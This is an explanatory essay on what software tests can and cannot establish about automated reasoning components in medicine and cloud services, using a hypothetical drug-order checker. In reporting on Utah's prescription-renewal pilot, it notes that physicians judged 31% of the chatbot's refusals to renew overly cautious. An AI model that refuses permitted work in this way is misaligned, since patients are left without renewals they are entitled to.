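# Testing automated reasoning components for high-stakes decisions: what software tests can and cannot guarantee

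## What a reasoning component is and what a test can show

An automated reasoning component is a part of a larger system that derives a conclusion, a plan or a verdict from inputs. Hospitals use such components to check drug orders, chip designers use them to approve circuits, and Utah has begun to let one renew prescriptions. An error can kill a patient or undermine a security guarantee, so the owner tests the component before relying on it by running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. If every test passes, what can the owner claim, particularly about the inputs that nobody tried?

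*Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a program that warns doctors when a transplant patient's medication clashes with a laboratory result. The first version caught 76% of the clashes and correctly stayed silent in 96% of the cases without one. The team fixed the bugs and retested on fictitious and real patients until both figures reached 100%. This is sensible practice, but because the team kept making repairs until the score was perfect, the score doesn't show whether the program has faults that the test patients didn't reveal.

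### Hand-written and learned components

A rule engine applies if-then rules to the facts of a case. Medi-Span, a commercial collection of drug rules, does this in hospital ordering systems to warn prescribers about overdoses, allergies and dangerous combinations. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied 358 hospitals that used it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. NASA put one in charge of its Deep Space 1 probe for a short experiment in May 1999.

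A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy many conditions at once, or reports that none exist. Amazon Web Services has formally verified the engine that decides who may access what in its cloud, and this kind of work relies on solvers. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, the engineers found the verification so brittle as the code grew that it delayed releases. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The case for trusting seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of code, rests on about 165,000 lines of proof written for one such checker, Isabelle.

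A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from very large amounts of writing. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and then either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. In July 2026, doctors still reviewed every renewal. By October, other companies had joined the state's experiment with their own pilots (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

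People write the logic of rule engines, solvers and proof checkers, and usually of planners too, so when such a component goes wrong, somebody can in principle find the faulty line. A language model gets its logic from training, which adjusts a huge number of numerical parameters until the outputs look right, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "check the kidneys". *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, which applies to both kinds of component. Established testing methods work less well on learned models. The paper attributes this to the scale and lack of structure of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and today's language models are far larger.

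Some systems combine the two sorts. Language models now write formal proofs, and as Donaldson points out, nobody has to trust the model if an independent checker accepts its proof. Users still have to trust the checker and whoever wrote the statement to be proved.

### A drug-order checker, as an illustration

A hypothetical drug-order checker handles orders for one drug. It blocks an order if the dose is above a limit and the patient either has low kidney function or takes an interacting drug. Weak kidneys clear the drug slowly and an interacting drug strengthens its effect, so a dose that one patient tolerates may poison another.

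That rule is a small specification, which is a statement of what a component must and must not do that is precise enough to check. The rule becomes precise only when somebody sets the limit and the threshold for "low" and lists the interacting drugs. Some teams write specifications that a computer can run. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes "executable requirements" for hospital alerts, which covered the settings where an alert applies, the events that trigger it, its logic and what happens after a clinician responds.

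A unit test checks one part in isolation, with a fixed input and an expected output. In the illustration, a tester might give the kidney part a value well under the threshold and expect the answer "low". Specification testing checks whether the component satisfies a stated property on many inputs. The tester could generate a million orders at or below the dose limit and confirm that the checker blocks none of them.

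An adversarial test suite is a set of inputs that testers build or search for to make the component fail. Examples include a missing kidney value, a dose in grams when the program requires milligrams, and an interacting drug under an unfamiliar brand name. Searching for such inputs can find failures that ordinary sampling misses. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average. Random sampling almost never produced a maze that the agents failed, but a deliberate search found some surprisingly simple mazes that they failed nearly every time.

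Each of these tests needs a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct. For the drug-order checker, it could be a pharmacist's verdict or a second program. Coverage is the share of a defined set, such as the branches in the code, that the tests exercise. The choice of set matters because a handful of orders can exercise every branch of the drug-order checker yet include almost none of the orders it could receive.

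### Why nobody can try every order

Suppose the invented checker accepts 1,000 dose levels, 150 kidney values and any subset of 40 other drugs. There are then 1,000 × 150 × 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, possible orders, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 5,200 years. Most of that total comes from the drug subsets, since each additional drug doubles the number of cases. Real patients' records hold far more than a kidney value and a drug list.

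In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) did the same calculation for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users need all of them to be correct because they cannot know in advance which ones they will use. This led Dijkstra to his well-known conclusion that software testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

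Dijkstra's argument was about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box and cannot try on every input. People tend to quote his sentence as if it always held, but the argument does not apply in two situations.

Tests can rule out faults in a component when its set of possible inputs is small enough to try in full. The kidney part of the drug-order checker accepts 150 values, which a tester can run in well under a second. If every value passes, the oracle is right, and the part always gives the same answer to the same input, then the part has no remaining faults. Language models often don't meet that last condition because they choose their words partly at random. Even if a model answers every question on a finite list correctly once, that does not show how it will answer next time.

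In the other situation, an argument covers the inputs that the tests leave out. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes studying a program's internal structure and becoming convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". In the illustration, suppose a reader of the code establishes that the dose part depends only on the dose and the kidney part only on the kidney value, that the interaction part looks up each drug separately, and that the verdict depends only on the three yes-or-no answers. Then 1,199 tests are enough, instead of 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>: 1,000 for the dose, 150 for the kidney value, 41 for the drugs (each drug alone, and an empty list) and 8 for the combinations of answers.

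The argument now depends entirely on reading the code correctly. If a programmer added an exemption for patients taking two particular drugs together, the checker can pass all 1,199 tests and still let a dangerous order through. Nobody could offer a comparable argument for a language model doing the same job, since any word in the order might affect the verdict.

### The right specification, and the system around the component

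A component can meet its specification on every input and still do harm. Engineers verify a component by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether that specification is the right one. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes two common ways that code can conform to its specification and still be faulty. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, or it may depend on an assumption that fails in practice.

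*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine such malfunctions in hospitals. One organisation had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them quit. The rule identified these drugs by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Once the spray was in the drug database, the rule automatically counted it as a drug for quitting smoking, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray only for their eyes. The rule was still working as specified. One of the researchers noticed the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. Tests written before the spray existed would still have passed, because none of their test patients could have been taking it.

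A component can also score much higher when tested alone than when tested as part of an installed system. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals, runs a yearly test of drug-order checking. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live system, licensed prescribers place a set of unsafe orders, and the score is the share of orders that set off a correct warning. Co and colleagues ran a 2018 version of this test on Medi-Span, a drug-order checking product, on its own with every alert switched on. It scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 65.7% that year, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. On orders unsuitable for the patient's age, Medi-Span alone scored 100%, while the hospitals averaged 22%.

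The researchers attribute most of the gap to local configuration. Hospitals choose which alerts to use, and the brand of electronic record system accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The comparison somewhat favors the product tested alone, because needless warnings do not lower the score and a real hospital has reason to switch some of them off. Hospitals did better in one category, drugs given by the wrong route, where they scored 95.3% and Medi-Span scored 50%, presumably because something else in the ordering system caught the error. A component's result can therefore overstate or understate the performance of the system that contains it.

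Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the passing mark at warnings for at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass while missing four in ten of them.

A program is less likely to be correct the more parts it has. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p<sup>N</sup>. A program with 100 parts, each 99% likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37% chance of being correct.

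### Four strengths of claim

Which of four claims the owner can make after testing depends on how the tests were created. The claim about failure rates refers to an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in real use.

| Claim | What can deliver it | Drug-order checker (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | One failing test, from any source, with a correct oracle | The checker allows twice the limit for a patient with failing kidneys |
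| These cases pass | Any test suite with a correct oracle | All 300 test orders get the verdict that a pharmacist wrote down |
| The failure rate is below p, with stated confidence, under a stated operational profile | Enough tests, drawn at random from that profile | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 order in 1,000 on these wards gets a wrong verdict |
| No input in a defined set fails | Testing the whole set, tests plus an argument for the rest, or proof | No order above the limit goes through for any patient with low kidney function |

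Of the four claims, the claim that a fault exists is the most secure, because later successes cannot overturn it. Many passed tests are not enough to establish a failure rate. The Leapfrog orders are a selection of serious errors, so a score of 94% on them does not mean that the checker has a 94% chance of handling the next order properly. A low failure rate also does not rule out an input that causes a terrible failure, as the maze agents show. A proof can rule out such an input within the defined set, but only under assumptions that the proof itself does not establish.

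Owners and regulators often have evidence for several of these claims at once. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. Counting approval by either physician raises the figure to 97%. Physicians called 31% of the chatbot's decisions not to renew overly cautious. These results cover only the reviewed cases, and the oracle was Doctronic's own physicians, who sometimes disagreed with each other. The results could support a claim about the failure rate, but only for patients and requests like those in the sample.

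The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that an outside team identified potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system. The office still concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. These findings are compatible because the team tested hostile inputs, while the office's conclusion concerns the expected mix of ordinary ones. In the pilot's second phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases, so the assurance that most renewals are safe will then depend on a claim about cases no physician has seen.

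## Writing the requirements and deciding what counts as a correct answer

Suppose the hospital policy behind the hypothetical drug-order checker reads: "Patients with low kidney function should not receive high doses of this drug." A pharmacist can work with that sentence, but a tester can't because it doesn't specify which orders the checker has to block.

The tester first needs answers to some dull questions. Does "high" refer to a single tablet or to the whole day's intake? A patient who takes 15 mg twice a day is under a 20 mg limit on one reading and over it on the other. Does "should not" mean that the checker blocks the order, or that it displays a warning that the doctor can dismiss? What should happen when the kidney value sits exactly on the threshold, or when the record has no kidney value at all? If the hospital settles on a daily limit of 20 mg, a threshold of 60 and a block,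 the sentence becomes a property that a program can check on any number of orders:

*If the daily dose is above 20 mg and the kidney value is below 60, the verdict is "block".*

A checker that blocks every order also satisfies this property, so the tester needs a second one: if the verdict is "block", then the daily dose is above 20 mg and the patient has either a kidney value below 60 or an interacting drug. Once the tester adds interacting drugs to the first property, the two properties together determine the verdict for every order with complete data. Someone with clinical authority has to choose a separate rule for orders without a kidney value, because blocking such an order delays treatment and approving it risks an overdose.

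### An ambiguity that passes its own tests

The phrase "kidney value" is still ambiguous. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and they can use several formulas to do so. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) describes a 63-year-old woman with obesity who takes 40 mg of olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, every day. Much like the invented rule, the European product information sets a limit of 20 mg a day for patients whose creatinine clearance is between 20 and 60 mL/min. Some of her estimates are above 60 and others are below it.

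| Way of estimating her kidney function | Result | Verdict of the invented checker on 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's figure, scaled to a standard body size | 56 | Block |
| The same figure, converted to her own body size | 63 | Approve |
| Cockcroft–Gault formula, adjusted body weight | 55 | Block |
| Cockcroft–Gault formula, actual body weight | 77 | Approve |

Laboratories scale their kidney function figure to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, so a doctor multiplies it by the patient's own body surface area and divides by 1.73 to get the patient's actual clearance. The olmesartan limit relies on Cockcroft–Gault, an older formula that uses body weight, and nobody has validated a single way of choosing the weight for obese patients.

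Suppose the hospital's pharmacists meant actual clearance, but the programmer took "kidney value" to mean the number on the laboratory report. Dworakowska and colleagues describe a frail older woman with a body surface area of 1.37 square metres. If the laboratory reported 65 for a woman of her size, her actual clearance would be 65 × 1.37 / 1.73, or about 51. The pharmacists would want the checker to block 40 mg, but it would approve the dose because it uses the reported 65.

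The programmer's tests don't reveal this error. They check that the checker blocks an order at a value of 59 and approves orders at 60 and 61, and they may also include a million random orders that all satisfy the property. All the tests pass because they rely on the same misreading as the code. More tests by the same person would raise the coverage without revealing the error. A test could reveal it if a pharmacist who had not seen the code described a patient by age, height, weight and creatinine level, and wrote down whether the order should be blocked.

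For each drug, the specification has to state the formula, the units and which body weight to use, because no general convention would work for all drugs. The product information for empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that the woman in the table also takes, bases the threshold on the laboratory's scaled figure. By that figure she doesn't qualify for the higher dose, even though her actual clearance is 63.

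### When nobody knows the right output

Even with a clear requirement, the tester needs a test oracle to judge the outputs. This is easy for the dose rule, which only requires comparing two numbers. But suppose the hospital asks a component to plan the daily timetable of a patient on twelve drugs, some of which must not be taken close together. A pharmacist might need an hour to work out a good timetable, and couldn't do it for thousands of test patients.

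Testers call this the oracle problem. Donaldson traces it to Elaine Weyuker, who wrote the classic work on "non-testable" programs, whose correct output nobody knows in advance. He encountered the problem when testing compilers for computer graphics. The graphics language has deliberately loose rules for rounding numbers to suit many kinds of chip, so a program written in it has no single correct image.

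Testers can get around this problem by writing the specification a second time, independently, and having domain experts settle the differences. Donaldson's group did this for the control-flow rules of SPIR-V, an intermediate language used in compiling graphics programs. The official rules were complex and did not fully match what their designers intended, so the group could not use them as the oracle. It wrote a small formal model and compared it with the official text, the existing test suites, a validation tool and the judgement of engineers at Google. Whenever the model disagreed with one of these, at least one of the two was wrong, and the group found and fixed the error. The official SPIR-V specification now contains the resulting simpler rules. NASA's testers also wrote an oracle in logic, for the planner on Deep Space 1.

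This is slow and requires experts who will argue about details. Differential testing needs much less of their time. The tester runs two implementations on the same input and investigates every disagreement. Csmith generates random C programs and compares the results of different compilers. It found hundreds of bugs in two of the most widely used C compilers. An undergraduate in Donaldson's group adapted it to OpenCL, a language for graphics chips, and found more than 50 bugs, mostly in commercial compilers.

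Disagreement between two programs is good evidence of a fault only where the specification allows a single answer. Two graphics chips, for example, may draw slightly different images and both be correct. Agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness, because two teams can make the same mistake. If the hospital hired a second programmer to build the drug-order checker from the same policy, that person might well use the laboratory's figure too, and both programs would then approve the same overdoses.

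### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes a testing method that needs neither a known answer nor a second program. The tester takes one input, derives others from it, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, every row of a database table either satisfies a condition such as "c is greater than 5", fails it, or has no value for c. Separate queries for these three groups must together return the whole table. If they don't, the database has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing what the table contains.

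Donaldson used the same idea for the graphics compilers. His group's tool changed a program in ways that should not affect the picture, ran both versions on the same chip and compared the images. Comparing each compiler only with itself avoided the rounding problem. The tool found bugs on every combination of chip and driver that the group tried. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Semantic fusion, a related technique, tests solvers.

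For the drug-order checker, a natural relation is that raising the dose alone must never turn a block into an approval. Write v(d) for the verdict on daily dose d, with everything else about the patient fixed. Then for any two doses d₁ < d₂:

*if v(d₁) = block, then v(d₂) = block.*

With 1,000 dose levels there are 499,500 pairs of doses per patient, but the tester only has to compare the 999 neighbouring pairs. If the verdict changes from block to approval between two distant doses, it must also do so between two neighbouring doses in that range.

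Suppose the programmer stored doses as text, so the computer compares them character by character, as in a dictionary. For a patient with weak kidneys, whose limit is 20 mg, the checker blocks 99 mg because "99" comes after "20", but approves 100 mg because "100" comes before "20". These two results violate the relation, so the tester can detect the fault without knowing the limit.

The relation doesn't expose the misread kidney value, because the frail woman with a reported 65 gets an approval at every dose, so no block ever turns into an approval. It would also miss a limit mistyped as 200 and a checker that approves everything. *Metamorphic Coverage* proposes judging relations by the code that runs for some of the related inputs but not for others. By that measure, the dose relation is a poor test of the kidney part, which runs the same way for both orders.

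A different relation, which requires the same verdict for any two patients with the same actual clearance, would reveal the misreading. The small woman with a reported 65 and an average-sized woman with a reported 51 both have a clearance of about 51, yet the faulty checker approves 40 mg for one and blocks it for the other. But a programmer who had misread "kidney value" would be unlikely to think of that relation.

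Relations can also be wrong. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* gives the dose of apixaban, a drug against blood clots, for patients with a new clot in the lung: 10 mg twice a day for a week, then 5 mg twice a day. A checker that also catches doses that are too low should block 5 mg on the first day and approve 10 mg. A test based on the dose relation would report this correct behaviour as a fault. As Donaldson remarks, metamorphic relations are in effect partial specifications, so they need the same review as any other requirement.

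### Checking the evidence instead of the answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a solver proposes a timetable for a patient on twelve drugs, a short program can confirm that no two drugs that must be kept apart are scheduled too close together. If the solver reports that no valid timetable exists, it has to supply a proof for a proof checker to examine. In both cases, the hospital only has to trust the checker.

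*Position* (2026) argues that in systems that use language models, the model should propose answers and a sound checker should certify them. One objection is that a strong enough language model could also do the checking. The paper argues that any learned judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, and that even strong ones do so too often to meet its target of fewer than 1% violations. That seems right for current judges, but the argument depends on error rates and could weaken as models improve.

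A certificate shows only that the solver correctly answered the formal question it was given. If the timetable program received the wrong list of forbidden pairs, a timetable that harms the patient can still pass the check.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. The company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. A solver then checks whether the claim must be true given the rules and premises. If so, the result is VALID.

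In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues use the price list of an imaginary park to show what the solver adds. A senior citizen asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says it isn't. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that a visitor who first buys $15 of credit for $9 can get in for $35.34, including tax. People and language models tend to miss such combinations of rules.

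AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends separate tests for the rules and for the translation. To test the rules, the service generates scenarios that the rules allow, and a person who knows the policy acts as the oracle, deciding whether each scenario should be possible. In the guide's example, a policy grants parental leave after 12 months of full-time work, but the service generates a scenario in which an employee who has worked for only 3 months is eligible. The reviewer rejects it. Because this test involves no translation, the rejection shows that a rule is missing or incorrect.

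Question-and-answer tests check the translation as well as the rules. A tester writes the question "I've been working here for 2 years full-time. Can I take parental leave?", adds a full-sentence chatbot answer saying yes, and expects the result VALID. If the translation sets the months of service to 2 instead of 24, the test fails. AWS suggests starting with the scenarios, so that if a question-and-answer test fails later, the tester can check the translation first.

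In June 2026, AWS added a workflow that changes a policy until it passes the customer's own tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but a perfect score afterwards is weak evidence that the policy is correct, because the policy was changed to pass those tests. The same was true of the transplant program, which its developers repaired until it scored 100%. The customer should withhold some tests from the workflow and run them only at the end.

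#### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but doesn't define accuracy or name a test set. The matching figure in the company's research is soundness, which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested the service three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents and required three translations to agree. Results from the same run vary greatly depending on the measure.

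| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that are not wrong approvals | 1,679 of 1,689 (99.4%) |
| Precision | Approvals that are right | 169 of 179 (94.4%) |
| Recall | Correct answers that get an approval | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Accuracy in the usual sense | Decisions that are right | 717 of 1,689 (about 42%) |

A service that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two thirds of the test answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention and that readers need to see recall alongside it. They chose it because a chatbot operator wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. Precision matters more to someone who has just received an approval, and about one approval in 18 was wrong.

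The low recall is partly deliberate, since the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a human, but other methods have higher recall. When An and colleagues asked a language model to judge the answers and required three votes to agree, this method approved 32.4% of the correct answers, with 30 wrong approvals instead of 10. Whether the higher recall is worth the extra wrong approvals depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. The test set is somewhat artificial, because the researchers made most of its wrong answers mechanically, by deleting conditions or reversing claims, and real chatbots may err in other ways.

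#### Why a sound solver doesn't repair a translation

If an employee has worked for 12 weeks and the translation sets the months of service to 12, the solver will prove that the employee is eligible for leave. The proof is valid, but it applies to someone who has worked there for a year. A better solver would produce the same proof, because the error is in the translation.

AWS's remedy is to translate several times and compare the results, which is a form of differential testing. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut approvals of correct answers from 317 to 169. If all the models misread a phrase in the same way, their translations agree and the system assigns full confidence to the misreading.

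In a small case study, An and colleagues compared an automatic formalisation of the airline Ryanair's refund policy with a version that a person had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test items, the corrected version reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised approvals of the 44 correct answers from 11 to 20. About a third of the items were not used in making the corrections. The review also showed that the policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, an ambiguity that logic alone could not have settled.

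### How often formal statements miss what people meant

The best measurements of this problem come from mathematics. Developers test AI provers on collections of math problems, each written in ordinary language and in Lean, a widely used proof checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five of these collections and found many formal statements that didn't match the original problem or that nobody could prove. Many people treat the scores as beyond dispute because Lean checks every proof, but Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the ordinary wording.

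Sometimes the formal version leaves out part of the problem. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean statement contains only the inequality. Lean's arithmetic causes other mismatches. To give every expression a value, Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 minus 3 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Another problem had contradictory conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" it without doing the intended mathematics.

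The same thing can happen when testing the drug-order checker. If a tester writes a property for patients with kidney values below 60 and the generator only produces values from 60 upwards, the property passes on a million orders even though none of them met its condition. A tester can detect this by counting the orders that meet the condition, which takes one extra line of code.

The audit's automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because the 10,318 problems include overlapping versions of the same collections, so some faults appear several times, and many of the 4,833 findings are warnings about expressions that may be harmless, such as a division without a guard against zero. Half of the 398 are the 199 statements in one collection, ProverBench, that Lean would accept as true without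 proof. Another 79 are statements for which the checkers found a counterexample.

Mechanical checks miss most errors of meaning. In the original version of ProofNet, a collection of 371 textbook problems, these checks certified only 5 faults. *Ground False* reports a fuller audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, which found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful to the original problem, 56% in all. In all these cases, Lean's verdict on whether a proof established the formal statement would still have been correct.

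Such faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the correction; afterwards, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. Statements weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

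### Requirements that nobody wrote down

All of these methods compare the component with something that a person has already expressed, so they can miss a requirement that nobody stated, such as taking into account why a drug is prescribed. When doctors prescribe apixaban to prevent strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, they halve the usual dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and raised creatinine. According to *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, these criteria do not apply when the drug is treating a clot in the lung, so the same patient would then need the full dose.

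If a hospital writes its specification from the stroke-prevention rule and the order form has no field for the reason for treatment, the checker will block the correct dose for the patient with a clot. A second team working from the same document would build the same rule, so the two programs would agree. The dose relation would still hold, and a certificate would still confirm that the checker applied the rule properly. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

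People catch some omissions by reading the rules carefully, but they are not very good at it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models audited 50 theorem statements from a leading journal after people had formalised and reviewed them. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In 7 other cases, they found that the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones.

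AI review has improved quickly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-5.2, on a set of problems with known faults. It found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. The *Annals* auditors still checked every finding by hand, and a hospital would need to do the same.

Showing reviewers what the rules permit, instead of the rules themselves, also helps. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) built a tool that works out which requests a cloud access policy allows and describes them in readable form. The tool discards a simplified description if it differs too much from the exact one. In their user study, the accuracy of people reviewing policy changes went from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. AWS's scenarios use a similar idea, since most people find it easier to recognise an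 absurd case than to notice a missing clause.

A success that comes too easily is also worth checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI prover that resolved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems with a trivial proof, which revealed that the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask.

Even a review of scenarios can vary only the things that the specification includes as variables. To find missing variables, the hospital has to study the work itself. For the drug-order checker, a tester could sit with pharmacists while they approve real orders, write down everything they look at, and mark each item that the checker never receives. The tester would probably find within a morning that the reason for treatment is one of these items.

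## Choosing unit tests and scenarios, and measuring how much they cover

The hypothetical drug-order checker accepts about 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> different orders, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. Testers have standard methods for choosing which orders to try and standard measures of how much of the program those orders exercise. NASA used some of these methods on the planner that flew on Deep Space 1, and its engineers published unusually detailed results, including what went wrong.

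### Choosing values and combinations

Programmers often make mistakes at limits, for example by writing "20 or more" when they mean "above 20". NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page in the agency's software handbook, therefore recommends testing just below, at and just above each limit. For a patient with a kidney value of 40, the tester would enter daily doses of 19, 20 and 21 mg and expect the checker to block only the 21 mg dose. These tests would also catch a limit mistyped as 25 or 200, because the checker would then approve 21 mg.

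Tests at 19, 20 and 21 mg don't expose the mistake of storing doses as text, because the computer still puts "19", "20" and "21" in the right order. But it puts "100" before "20" and "9" after it. A tester who knew how the program stores doses would also test where the number of digits changes, at 9 and 10 mg and at 99 and 100 mg, but the hospital's policy gives no reason to choose these values.

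Other faults appear only for particular combinations of values. The checker's three conditions are A (the daily dose is above 20 mg), B (the kidney value is below 60) and C (the patient takes an interacting drug). Their values are written in that order, so TTF means a high dose, weak kidneys and no interacting drug. The checker should block an order if A and (B or C) is true.

The simplest way to vary several parameters is to start from an ordinary case and change one parameter at a time. This takes 1 + Σ(v<sub>i</sub> − 1) tests, where v<sub>i</sub> is the number of values of parameter i. When a test fails, the tester knows which change caused the failure. Starting from FFF, the method gives FFF, TFF, FTF and FFT. A block requires two conditions at once, so the right verdict on all four is "approve", and a checker that approves everything would pass. Starting from TTF would work much better,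 since changing either of the first two conditions then changes the verdict.

All-pairs selection ensures that any two values of different parameters occur together in at least one test. For the checker, the orders FFF, FTT, TFT and TTF are enough. Together they cover all 12 pairs of values, such as a high dose with weak kidneys or a high dose with healthy kidneys. This set would catch a checker that approves everything, but not one that blocks every high dose regardless of the patient, because only the order TFF reveals that fault.

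The reduction from eight tests to four is small, but it grows quickly with the number of parameters. For k parameters with v values each, the number of all-pairs tests is proportional to (v/2) log<sub>2</sub> k. Smith, Feather and Muscettola calculated in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that 175 tests would cover all pairs for a planner with about 140 parameters and three values for each. Trying every combination would take more than 10<sup>66</sup> tests.

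### Measuring what the tests exercise

Coverage measures show which parts of the program the tests reach. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that run during the tests. Suppose the checker's code first sets the verdict to "approve" and then changes it to "block" if A and (B or C) is true. A test with a single blocked order runs both statements, so statement coverage is 100% even though no test has shown the checker approving an order.

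Branch coverage, or decision coverage, requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. The two orders TTT and FFF achieve this. They also make each of the three conditions true once and false once, which testers call condition coverage. But a checker that used only the kidney value would give the right verdict on both orders.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. For each condition, the tests must include two cases in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. An online course at TU Delft finds these cases by flipping one condition at a time in each row of the truth table and keeping the pairs with different outcomes. For A and (B or C), this gives the following pairs:

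- **A:** the checker blocks TTF and approves FTF.
- **B:** the checker blocks TTF and approves TFF.
- **C:** the checker blocks TFT and approves TFF.

The pairs overlap, so four tests are enough: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, compared with 2<sup>n</sup> for the full truth table. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

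| Order (A, B, C) | Correct verdict | One change at a time, from FFF | All pairs | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Block | | | |
| TTF | Block | | Yes | Yes |
| TFT | Block | | Yes | Yes |
| TFF | Approve | Yes | | Yes |
| FTT | Approve | | Yes | |
| FTF | Approve | Yes | | Yes |
| FFT | Approve | Yes | | |
| FFF | Approve | Yes | Yes | |

The MC/DC tests catch the mistake if a programmer writes "and" for "or" or forgets a condition, but they miss several serious faults. For example, none of the three selections includes TTT, so a programmer could write "B or C, but not both" and the code would still pass. The checker would then approve a high dose for a patient who has weak kidneys and takes an interacting drug, which is the most dangerous case.

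The tests can also miss a wrong dose limit. If the tester uses 40 mg as the high dose and 10 mg as the low one, the four tests pass with any limit from 10 to 39 mg. And if the programmer forgets a special rule the hospital wants for orders without a kidney value, coverage stays at 100%, because it measures only code that exists.

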